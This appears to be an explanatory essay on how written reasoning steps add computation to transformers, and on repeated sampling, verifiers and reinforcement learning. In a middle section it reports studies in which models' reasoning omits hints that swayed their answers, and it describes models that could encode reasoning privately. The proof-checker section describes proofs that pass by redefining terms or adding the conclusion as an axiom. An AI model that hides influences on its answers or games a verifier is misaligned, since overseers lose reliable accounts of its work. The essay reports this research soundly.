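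These results are better than those in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, which reported complete failure on this kind of puzzle. But they improve surprisingly little with model size. Larger models were much better at handling ten paths instead of two or three, but GPT-4o managed only two more steps than the small transformer. Increasing the small transformer's depth from eight layers to as many as 32 didn't help.

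The scoring was also generous, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of paths. Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters was almost perfect on five-step puzzles with four or five paths, but performed at chance on those with two, three or ten.

On six-step puzzles, every model that Xu and colleagues trained did no better than chance at naming the right path, so its answers were guesses. That word doesn't fit the same model's nearly perfect answers to shorter puzzles, although both kinds of answer came from a single prediction.

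Models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Yet models trained only on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles of up to eight steps, so they could carry out longer chains of steps than they could learn from scratch.

The likely reason is that the training gave no credit for partial progress. A network that correctly traced three of six steps couldn't identify the right path, so it scored no better than one that traced none, and the gradient did little to move it toward the method. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long puzzles. Those models could build on the easy cases and learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

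The errors suggest that models ran out of steps while using a sensible method. On puzzles longer than those in its training, 95 percent of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5's wrong answers were points on the correct path. The model had worked backward from the destination but stopped before reaching the point next to the center.

The exact limits are less certain than the pattern. Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only 100 examples of each type of puzzle, and tested it and GPT-5.4 on only 100. They say more data might extend the limit, but doubt that data alone would remove it. The puzzles also lack the clues that can make real problems easier, and the newest model in the study dates from March 2026.

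When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the path backward, one step at a time, the models learned to solve 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates, so the puzzles themselves were not the source of the difficulty.

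## How written steps add computation

Writing out the path helped Xu and colleagues' models because it lets a network carry out more operations in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

### How deep one forward pass can go

A forward pass usually runs through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. It performs billions of operations, most of them in parallel. Adding up 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions, but a computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing after 12 rounds. A calculation's *serial depth* is the length of its longest sequence of operations in which each one needs the result of the last, so this calculation has a serial depth of 12.

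*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper limits on this depth for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The largest model has 27 billion parameters and does roughly 54 billion operations for each prediction, but at most 11,662 of them have to happen one after another. The limit for the smallest, which has one billion parameters, is 4,490, so 27 times as many parameters raises the limit only about 2.6 times. Much of this depth is routine arithmetic, such as adding up products within a layer, so a limit in the thousands doesn't mean thousands of steps of reasoning.

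Within a pass, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, at the current position or earlier ones. If the network computes a result in its last layer, no layer is left to process it. But if the program writes the result as a token, the token enters the first layer of the next pass, and every layer can use it. With 1,000 written tokens, the largest Gemma model could in principle carry out a sequence of almost 12 million operations.

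### The parity of twelve digits

Suppose we ask a model for the *parity* of the string 101101110010. The parity is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number.

To answer in one prediction, the network has to combine all 12 digits in a single pass. It could combine them in pairs, then pair the results, and so on, finishing in four rounds. It could also count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. Both methods are shallow enough for a large network, but they are hard to learn from answers alone. A network that handles 11 digits correctly but ignores the twelfth is right on only half of all random strings, the same as guessing, so training barely rewards a method that is nearly right, as with the path puzzles. The network could memorize all 4,096 strings of 12 digits, but that wouldn't help it with a string of 13.

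Now suppose the model writes a running result after each digit. It starts from 0, keeps the previous result if the next digit is 0, and switches it if the digit is 1:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the string | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Result written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

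The last result is 1, so the number of 1s is odd (there are seven). Each prediction now needs only the previous result and one new digit, so the model has only four cases to learn. A string of 1,000 digits would take 1,000 written results, but no single step would be harder, as long as the model can keep finding its place in the string.

### What transformers can compute with and without steps

For longer and longer inputs, we can ask which problems a network of fixed depth can solve at all. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that the answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

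| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in the class L |
| Proportional to n | At least every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one reading |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in the class P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that moderately sized circuits of fixed depth can solve if their components can count inputs. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time.

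TC⁰ circuits can compute parity by counting the 1s, so the theory doesn't rule out a transformer computing it in one pass. But *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments suggesting that transformers need written steps for parity and multiplication anyway, and so can do less in one pass than the theoretical limits allow.

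A better example of a problem that seems to require steps is tracking the order of five cups while someone repeatedly rearranges them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) studies a mathematical version of this task, which most researchers believe lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, any transformer that must give the final order immediately will fail once the list of rearrangements is long enough. A transformer that writes down the order after each rearrangement can handle a list of any length.

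Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can use written steps to imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token, which records the machine's internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then uses attention to look up the last symbol written there. The machine's next step depends only on that symbol and its internal state, so the transformer can work it out in one pass.

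So t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of the machine. Conversely, an ordinary computer can reproduce a transformer's t tokens in time that grows roughly with t² + n². Polynomially many tokens therefore give a transformer the same power as a computer running for polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on the number of steps can imitate any Turing machine, and so can compute anything computable.

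The limits these theorems place on transformers without steps concern inputs of unbounded length, so they don't establish whether a particular model can handle 12 digits. The claim that such transformers can't solve particular problems outside TC⁰ also relies on unproved assumptions, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the next classes up. Such assumptions can turn out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies relied, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's disproof came with a machine-checked proof in Lean. Merrill and Sabharwal's results are unaffected because they rest on different assumptions.

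The constructions that show the power of written steps don't need those assumptions, but they use an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified network. They show only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never produce them. A polynomial number of passes through a large model could also take far too much computation to be practical.

### Learning when the steps are in the training data

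*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) considers what a model can learn if its training text includes the intermediate steps. The main result concerns *linear predictors*, which are much simpler than transformers. They score each possible next token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and pick the one with the highest score.

A linear predictor can't compute even the parity of two digits, a and b, in one step. It would have to answer 1 when exactly one digit is 1, but a weighted sum that rises when either digit changes from 0 to 1 rises further when both do. One written token solves the problem. The predictor first writes c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then answers 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1:

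| a | b | c, written first | a + b − 2c | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both steps compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The second can do more than the first because it uses a result that the predictor has already turned into a 0 or 1.

Malach extends this to any circuit made of such thresholds, with one written token for each component. A large enough circuit can carry out any efficient computer program on inputs of a given length, so a linear predictor can approximate any such program. It can also learn to do so efficiently from examples that include the right tokens. Malach calls next-token predictors "universal learners" in this sense.

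Written steps make some tasks much easier to learn. One example is computing the parity of an unknown selection of n digits. If the training data contains only strings and answers, common gradient-based methods need a number of training steps that grows like 2^n. If the data also shows intermediate results, a linear predictor can learn the task efficiently, and the number of written tokens needs to grow only like log n. Models that combine more digits at a time can use fewer tokens, but they are much harder to train.

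Malach also trained a network with 775 million parameters and no attention to multiply two four-digit numbers, using training data that wrote out every step of the multiplication. It got 96.9 percent of the products exactly right. GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 5.3 percent in another group's test. These results are from 2023 and don't measure current models, but they show that a simple network can do a lot when its training data breaks the task into small steps.

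That condition is hard to meet, because Malach's theorem assumes data with the right steps for the task, and most text gives only some of them. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out the failed approaches and the routine algebra. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) analyze learning both with visible steps and from questions and answers alone in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. They find that the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain, because the model applies the same function at every step. Finding useful steps from answers alone can still take a great deal of computation. Developers use reinforcement learning to encourage long chains without supplying every step.

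### Networks that reuse their layers

A *looped transformer* runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes earlier results showing that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. In other designs, a model passes its internal activations into the next pass instead of turning them into a token.

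Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for the depth between readable tokens. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations at each position in a layer, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A network with 100 layers, 16,384 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 9,000. Doubling d adds only 400, while running all the layers twice brings the total to 18,000. If the network passed its activations directly from one pass to the next 1,000 times, the total would be around nine million, with no readable text in between.

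No open model that reasons in text goes above 17,000 by this measure, and the figure has grown slowly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a partial exception to fixed layers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, another name for looping, and that part of its reasoning therefore doesn't appear in words. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers would, and doesn't suppress written steps. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

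Astra does seem unusually good at answering without written steps. In September 2026, Subramani asked it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The models had to identify the inventor from the name of an airport, and the airport from the city it serves. Each version of the question described the city less directly:

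| How the question described the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The models had to reply with one word, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens. The test was informal, with 20 or 50 samples per question, and a model may sometimes reach the answer without using one of the facts. Still, it was clear that Astra could do more than Sol without writing out steps, and that Astra had a limit.

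Subramani suspects that looping helps because a network stores some facts in its early layers. A loop runs those layers again, so the network can retrieve a fact it needs later in the computation. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra being a more intelligent model, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the number of layers doesn't reliably indicate how many facts a model can link in one prediction.

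### Working state and explanation

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that we should see a model's written steps as its working state, meaning the information it needs to continue. It is easy to read them instead as a report of how the model thinks.

The model has been compared to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Everything they want to keep has to go on the board, but it doesn't have to make sense to anyone else. They can do several calculations in their head and write only the result, or use a private code.

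A language model is in a similar position, because only the text carries information from one pass to the next. Programs store activations from earlier passes to save time, but the network could recompute them all from the text, so storing them adds no information.

Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between state and explanation with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes the sequence needs the first five numbers to compute the sixth, but those numbers don't explain how it got 42. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well but mislead anyone who took them literally.

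The running results in the parity example are a state in this sense. They are accurate and the model needs them, but they don't show how the network combined two digits. A model could even use "cat" for odd and "dog" for even.

Real models learned words by predicting human text, so they have a reason to use them in the ordinary way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect written steps to be fairly readable, but warn that much more training aimed at solving problems could weaken the effect. They also argue that a model can't keep all its work out of the text when a problem needs more operations in sequence than one pass allows, because some intermediate results have to be written down. The model still doesn't have to write down every influence on its answer.

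### How often the steps omit an influence

Researchers can test for omissions by planting a hint in a question. If a model changes its answer because of the hint, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. In a test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. The steps acknowledged the hint's influence at rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9 percent for hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

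The exact figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search is especially likely to overcount acknowledgments, because it can include text that mentions a hint without stating that the hint decided the answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used such a search to compare the steps with the final answer shown to the user. In 55.4 percent of the 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced, the steps mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't, so people who saw only the final answer would have missed it. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4 percent of cases, and neither did in 11.8 percent.

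Multiple-choice questions are a demanding test of honesty, but they are poorly suited to testing whether written steps help a model compute its answer. A hint can change the model's choice between A and B within a single pass, so the model doesn't need to write about the hint to use it. The results show that written steps are often incomplete as an explanation, but not that a model could do a long multiplication equally well without them.

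### Why a chain differs from repeated guessing

We can find out whether a model uses its written steps by changing them and checking whether its answer changes. Young describes an earlier study in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' written steps short, inserted mistakes and reworded them. The final answer depended on the steps much more in some tasks than in others, so on some questions the steps may contribute little to the answer.

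In the parity example, the final answer depends on the written results. If we change the third result from 0 to 1 and let the model continue correctly, every later result switches too, and the final answer becomes 0. The twelfth prediction is good only if the eleventh result is right, and that result depends on the ten before it.

If a model can't compute parity in one pass and is right half the time, twelve independent guesses will split about evenly between 0 and 1, and a majority vote will be no better than a coin toss. A model that instead wrote the running result with 99 percent accuracy at each of the twelve steps would get the final answer right about 89 percent of the time. Both methods produce twelve tokens, but only the chain uses each token to make the next one easier to predict. Independent guesses can still be useful if each has some chance of being right and there is a way to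 recognize the right answer.

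## Making many complete attempts and checking them

The word "guess" fits best when a program has a language model answer the same question many times and keeps an answer that passes a check. In this method, called *repeated sampling*, each answer is a complete attempt written one token at a time, and the attempts differ because the program draws different tokens. The check, called a *verifier*, might be a proof checker, a set of tests for a computer program, or another model.

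### The chance of at least one success

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of being correct, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is 1 percent, 250 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^250, or about 8 percent, which leaves a 92 percent chance of at least one success. When p is small, even odds take about 0.693/p attempts:

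| Chance per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors uses the same algebra, but there one wrong token ruins an answer, whereas here one correct attempt is enough. Even if only one answer in 23,000 were correct, as LeCun's formula gives for 1,000 tokens at an error rate of 1 percent, about 16,000 attempts would give an even chance of finding a correct one, provided that a verifier could recognize it. But each attempt needs a large enough chance of being correct, which is why blind search over random texts doesn't work.

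### Easy and hard problems in one set

Success usually rises more slowly across a set of problems than the formula suggests, because p varies from problem to problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH collection. A single attempt is right 27 percent of the time on average. If p were 27 percent for every problem, ten attempts would solve 96 percent of them. The success rates measured for each problem imply only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

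If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of problems, the share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, or 1/(k + 1). That leaves 9 percent unsolved after ten attempts and 1 percent after 100. If p were instead 50 percent for every problem, the first attempt would still solve half of them on average, but only 0.1 percent would remain unsolved after ten.

In the evenly spread set, doubling the number of attempts roughly halves the number of unsolved problems, which is an example of a *power law*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that, in real models, the chance that every attempt at a given problem failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of that chance over all problems followed a power law when enough of them were extremely hard.

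Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of adding a second model. Replacing some of Llama's attempts with attempts by Google's Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points on MATH. Iyengar calculated that the gain would have been 5 points if the models' failures had been independent.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times from the same prompt, with no feedback between attempts. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02 percent with one attempt to 7.1 percent with 10,000. On MATH, the coverage of the even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27 to 57 percent. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests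 problem, even with 10,000 attempts.

Coverage on MATH depends only on the final answer, so a problem counts as solved even if the model reached the answer by luck. To see how often this happened, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to school-level word problems, all with the right final answer. More than 90 percent of the solutions used valid reasoning. The check didn't cover Pythia, whose 57 percent coverage may include many problems solved by luck.

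The same paper also reports results on SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must fix real problems reported in software projects and each project's own tests check the fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. If every problem had a 15.9 percent chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent at a total cost of $10.80, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24 percent and cost $39.

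DeepMind had already used this method in AlphaCode, its 2022 system for programming contests. Brown and colleagues note that AlphaCode's performance kept improving with up to a million attempts per problem. To make the attempts more varied, DeepMind gave the model different descriptive tags.

### Votes and judges

Researchers can measure coverage on MATH because they already have the answers. Someone with a new problem has to choose among the attempts. Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer, taking the answer that scored highest with a *reward model* (a network trained to score answers), and weighting the votes by those scores. None of these methods improved much beyond about 100 attempts. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH were:

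| | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| The selection method that improved most | 40.5% | 41.4% |

A majority vote stops improving with more attempts because it settles on the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

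Using other language models as judges has a similar weakness. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge did. With 64 attempts per question, this raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

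Filtering attempts with a judge model can even lower the success rate. In a test with one attempt per software problem, it reduced the rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected some correct solutions and there were no other attempts to use instead.

### Tests that accept wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct attempt, but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If a program submits one of the accepted attempts at random, its chance of being right approaches

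p / (p + (1 − p)f)

as the number of attempts grows. This is a special case of a formula that Iyengar proves. It sets a limit that more attempts can't overcome:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Chance that a wrong attempt passes | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the values in the first row, 250 attempts have a 92 percent chance of including a correct one, but the program submits a correct one only half the time. The verifier has to be stricter when correct attempts are rarer.

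*Unit tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results, so a program can pass even if it fails on other inputs. Iyengar used more thorough tests to identify wrong solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The original tests had accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those by the much stronger GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

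*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that false positives become more common as attempts increase. A few attempts are enough for the easy tasks, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. A weak model therefore can't match the best models by making more attempts unless the verifier reliably filters out wrong programs.

Having models write the tests doesn't necessarily help. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that such tests concentrate on the kinds of mistakes models make and miss many that people make. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected solutions listed as correct.

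### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean comes much closer to an f of zero, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. A model's proof might still pass without proving the intended theorem, for example by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) guards against this with a program called Comparator, which compares the theorem and the definitions it depends on with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and checks the whole proof again in isolation.

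People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what they intended. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports this need, citing Anthropic's documentation of a proof that Claude found in November 2026. The proof shows that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, has no efficient formula of a certain kind. Lean and a second, independently written checker confirmed the formal proof, but neither can check whether its statements match everything in the 70-page paper.

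Some of the 2026 results are about guessing and checking itself. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. A computer can check one setting quickly, but there are 2^n settings, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. The exponential time hypothesis was that the time needed must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced disproofs in October. OpenAI's is an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially.

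OpenAI's model found its proof on October 16, and Lean verified it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the paper does, but one that is enough to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The dates don't show how many failed attempts came first, but that number doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

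### How many attempts the 2026 results took

Adamczewski and Bloom published unusually detailed records of attempts. They selected 68 unsolved conjectures from those collected or posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. They then ran more attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. These were the results across all of its attempts:

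| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | – |

If Astra had averaged even a 2 percent chance per attempt on those 172 problems, it would have had at least a 97 percent chance of solving one or more of them. So its chances were very low on most of the problems and high on a few, a pattern that makes success rise slowly with more attempts. It needed only a few attempts on the problems it solved.

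Astra worked for hours on each attempt, so these were not quick guesses. It could use Lean, other mathematical software and 476,000 research papers, and it could revise its work as it went. Its six disproofs of #74 used three distinct arguments.

Problem #1, from 1931, asks how small the largest number in a set of n numbers can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. In the powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), the largest number is half of 2^n, and the best earlier construction had reduced this to about 0.22 of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that the fraction couldn't be made arbitrarily small. Astra proved that it can, which required an argument covering arbitrarily large sets rather than a single example.

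Spending more on each problem can also help when there is no formal proof checker. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems in October and had experts grade the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that runs Astra with much more computation, solved nine for $1,888. In the project's first test, earlier that year, models confidently gave proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

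Most announcements give less information about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, which makes success rates impossible to calculate. But OpenAI gave a total when it released a large batch of results on October 6. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company's model solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given, or about 9 percent. OpenAI didn't identify the problems the model failed to solve.

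OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland considers this claim unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, instead used a large swarm of agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

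Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with formal proofs at first. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error.

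## What reinforcement learning adds, and what prediction scores miss

Repeated sampling leaves the model unchanged, so a problem that takes 69 attempts for even odds of a correct answer today will still take 69 tomorrow. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces complete attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training changes the parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, called the *reward*, can come from a verifier or from a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers. McGoldrick describes preference training as a shift from imitating text in general toward simulating a helpful assistant.

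### Two ways to make a token more likely

Both kinds of training adjust the same parameters, and both do it by raising and lowering the probabilities of tokens. They differ in where the tokens come from and why they become more likely:

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Existing documents | The model's own attempts |
| Tokens that become more likely | The ones that came next in the document | The ones in attempts that earned a high reward |
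| Feedback | A correct token at every position | Usually one score per attempt |
| Best possible result | Probabilities that match the text | The highest average reward |

In symbols, pretraining moves the parameters in the direction that raises the log-probability of a document's tokens:

∇ log p(x₁) + ∇ log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ∇ log p(xₙ | earlier tokens).

Here ∇ stands for the gradient. The basic formula of reinforcement learning, the *policy gradient*, is the average over the model's attempts y of

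R(y) × [∇ log p(y₁) + ∇ log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ∇ log p(yₙ | earlier tokens)],

where R(y) is the reward and every probability also depends on the task. The formula follows from the aim of raising the average reward, which is the sum of p(y) × R(y) over all possible attempts. Changing the parameters changes only p(y), and the gradient of p(y) is p(y) times the gradient of log p(y). Nobody can add up all possible attempts, but a program that draws attempts from the model already gets each one with probability p(y), so it can simply average over the ones it draws. The chain rule then splits log p(y) into one term per token.

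If every reward were 1 and the attempts came from existing documents, this would be the same as pretraining. Programs usually subtract the average reward from each R(y), which makes worse-than-average attempts less likely and the estimates less noisy.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a multiplication problem. In 20 of them it begins with "First", works through the steps and gets 18 right. In the other 80 it begins with "The", as in "The answer is", states a number immediately and gets 24 right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.42, so each right attempt has a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −0.42:

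| First token | Right | Wrong | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 2 | +9.6 |
| The | 24 | 56 | −9.6 |

Averaged over the 100 attempts, the gradient is +0.096 for the score of "First" and −0.096 for the score of "The". One update with a learning rate of 5, which is unrealistically large to make the effect visible, raises the probability of "First" from 20 to about 40 percent. The model's success rate then rises from 42 to 54 percent, even if it hasn't become better at either method.

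The word "First" becomes more likely because attempts that contain it succeed more often, not because anything in the training data labels it as correct. The method is crude, since every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including irrelevant remarks and harmless mistakes. Only the average over many attempts separates the useful tokens from the rest.

The two kinds of training also push toward different probabilities. If 70 of 100 documents answer a question correctly and 30 repeat a popular mistake, pretraining pushes the probability of the right answer toward 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, the average push on the right answer's score is p(1 − p), where p is the answer's current probability. This is positive for any probability between 0 and 100 percent, so the training keeps pushing toward certainty. A model that reaches 99 percent gives better answers but predicts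 those 100 documents less accurately.

McGoldrick uses two imaginary chess systems to explain the change. One learns from a database of grandmaster games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other has explored every possible game and plays the move with the highest chance of winning. Both produce one move at a time, but McGoldrick finds it strange to call the second a next-move predictor, because it picks moves for their chance of winning, whether or not anyone has played them.

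The analogy exaggerates the contrast. No language model can explore more than a tiny fraction of possible attempts, and reinforcement learning usually starts from a pretrained model. A closer comparison would be a chess program that first learned to imitate grandmasters and then improved by playing. Its knowledge of openings might still come mostly from the grandmasters, but their games would no longer determine which moves it preferred.

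### How much one verdict can teach

A score for a whole attempt is much less informative than a correct answer for every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a token of training text provides at most that much. Once a model has learned how common each token is, about 11 bits per token are left to learn, and about 3 if it also uses the context well. As a rough check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 30 trillion bits, by about 10 trillion training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

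A right-or-wrong verdict gives at most one bit of information, and only after the model has written a whole attempt. The original DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Ord guesses that a model uses about a million tokens to attempt a software task that takes people an hour and a half.

| Training | Tokens per correction or verdict | Most information per token |
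|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of the run | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems | more than 10,000 | less than 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long software tasks | about 1 million | less than 0.000001 bits |

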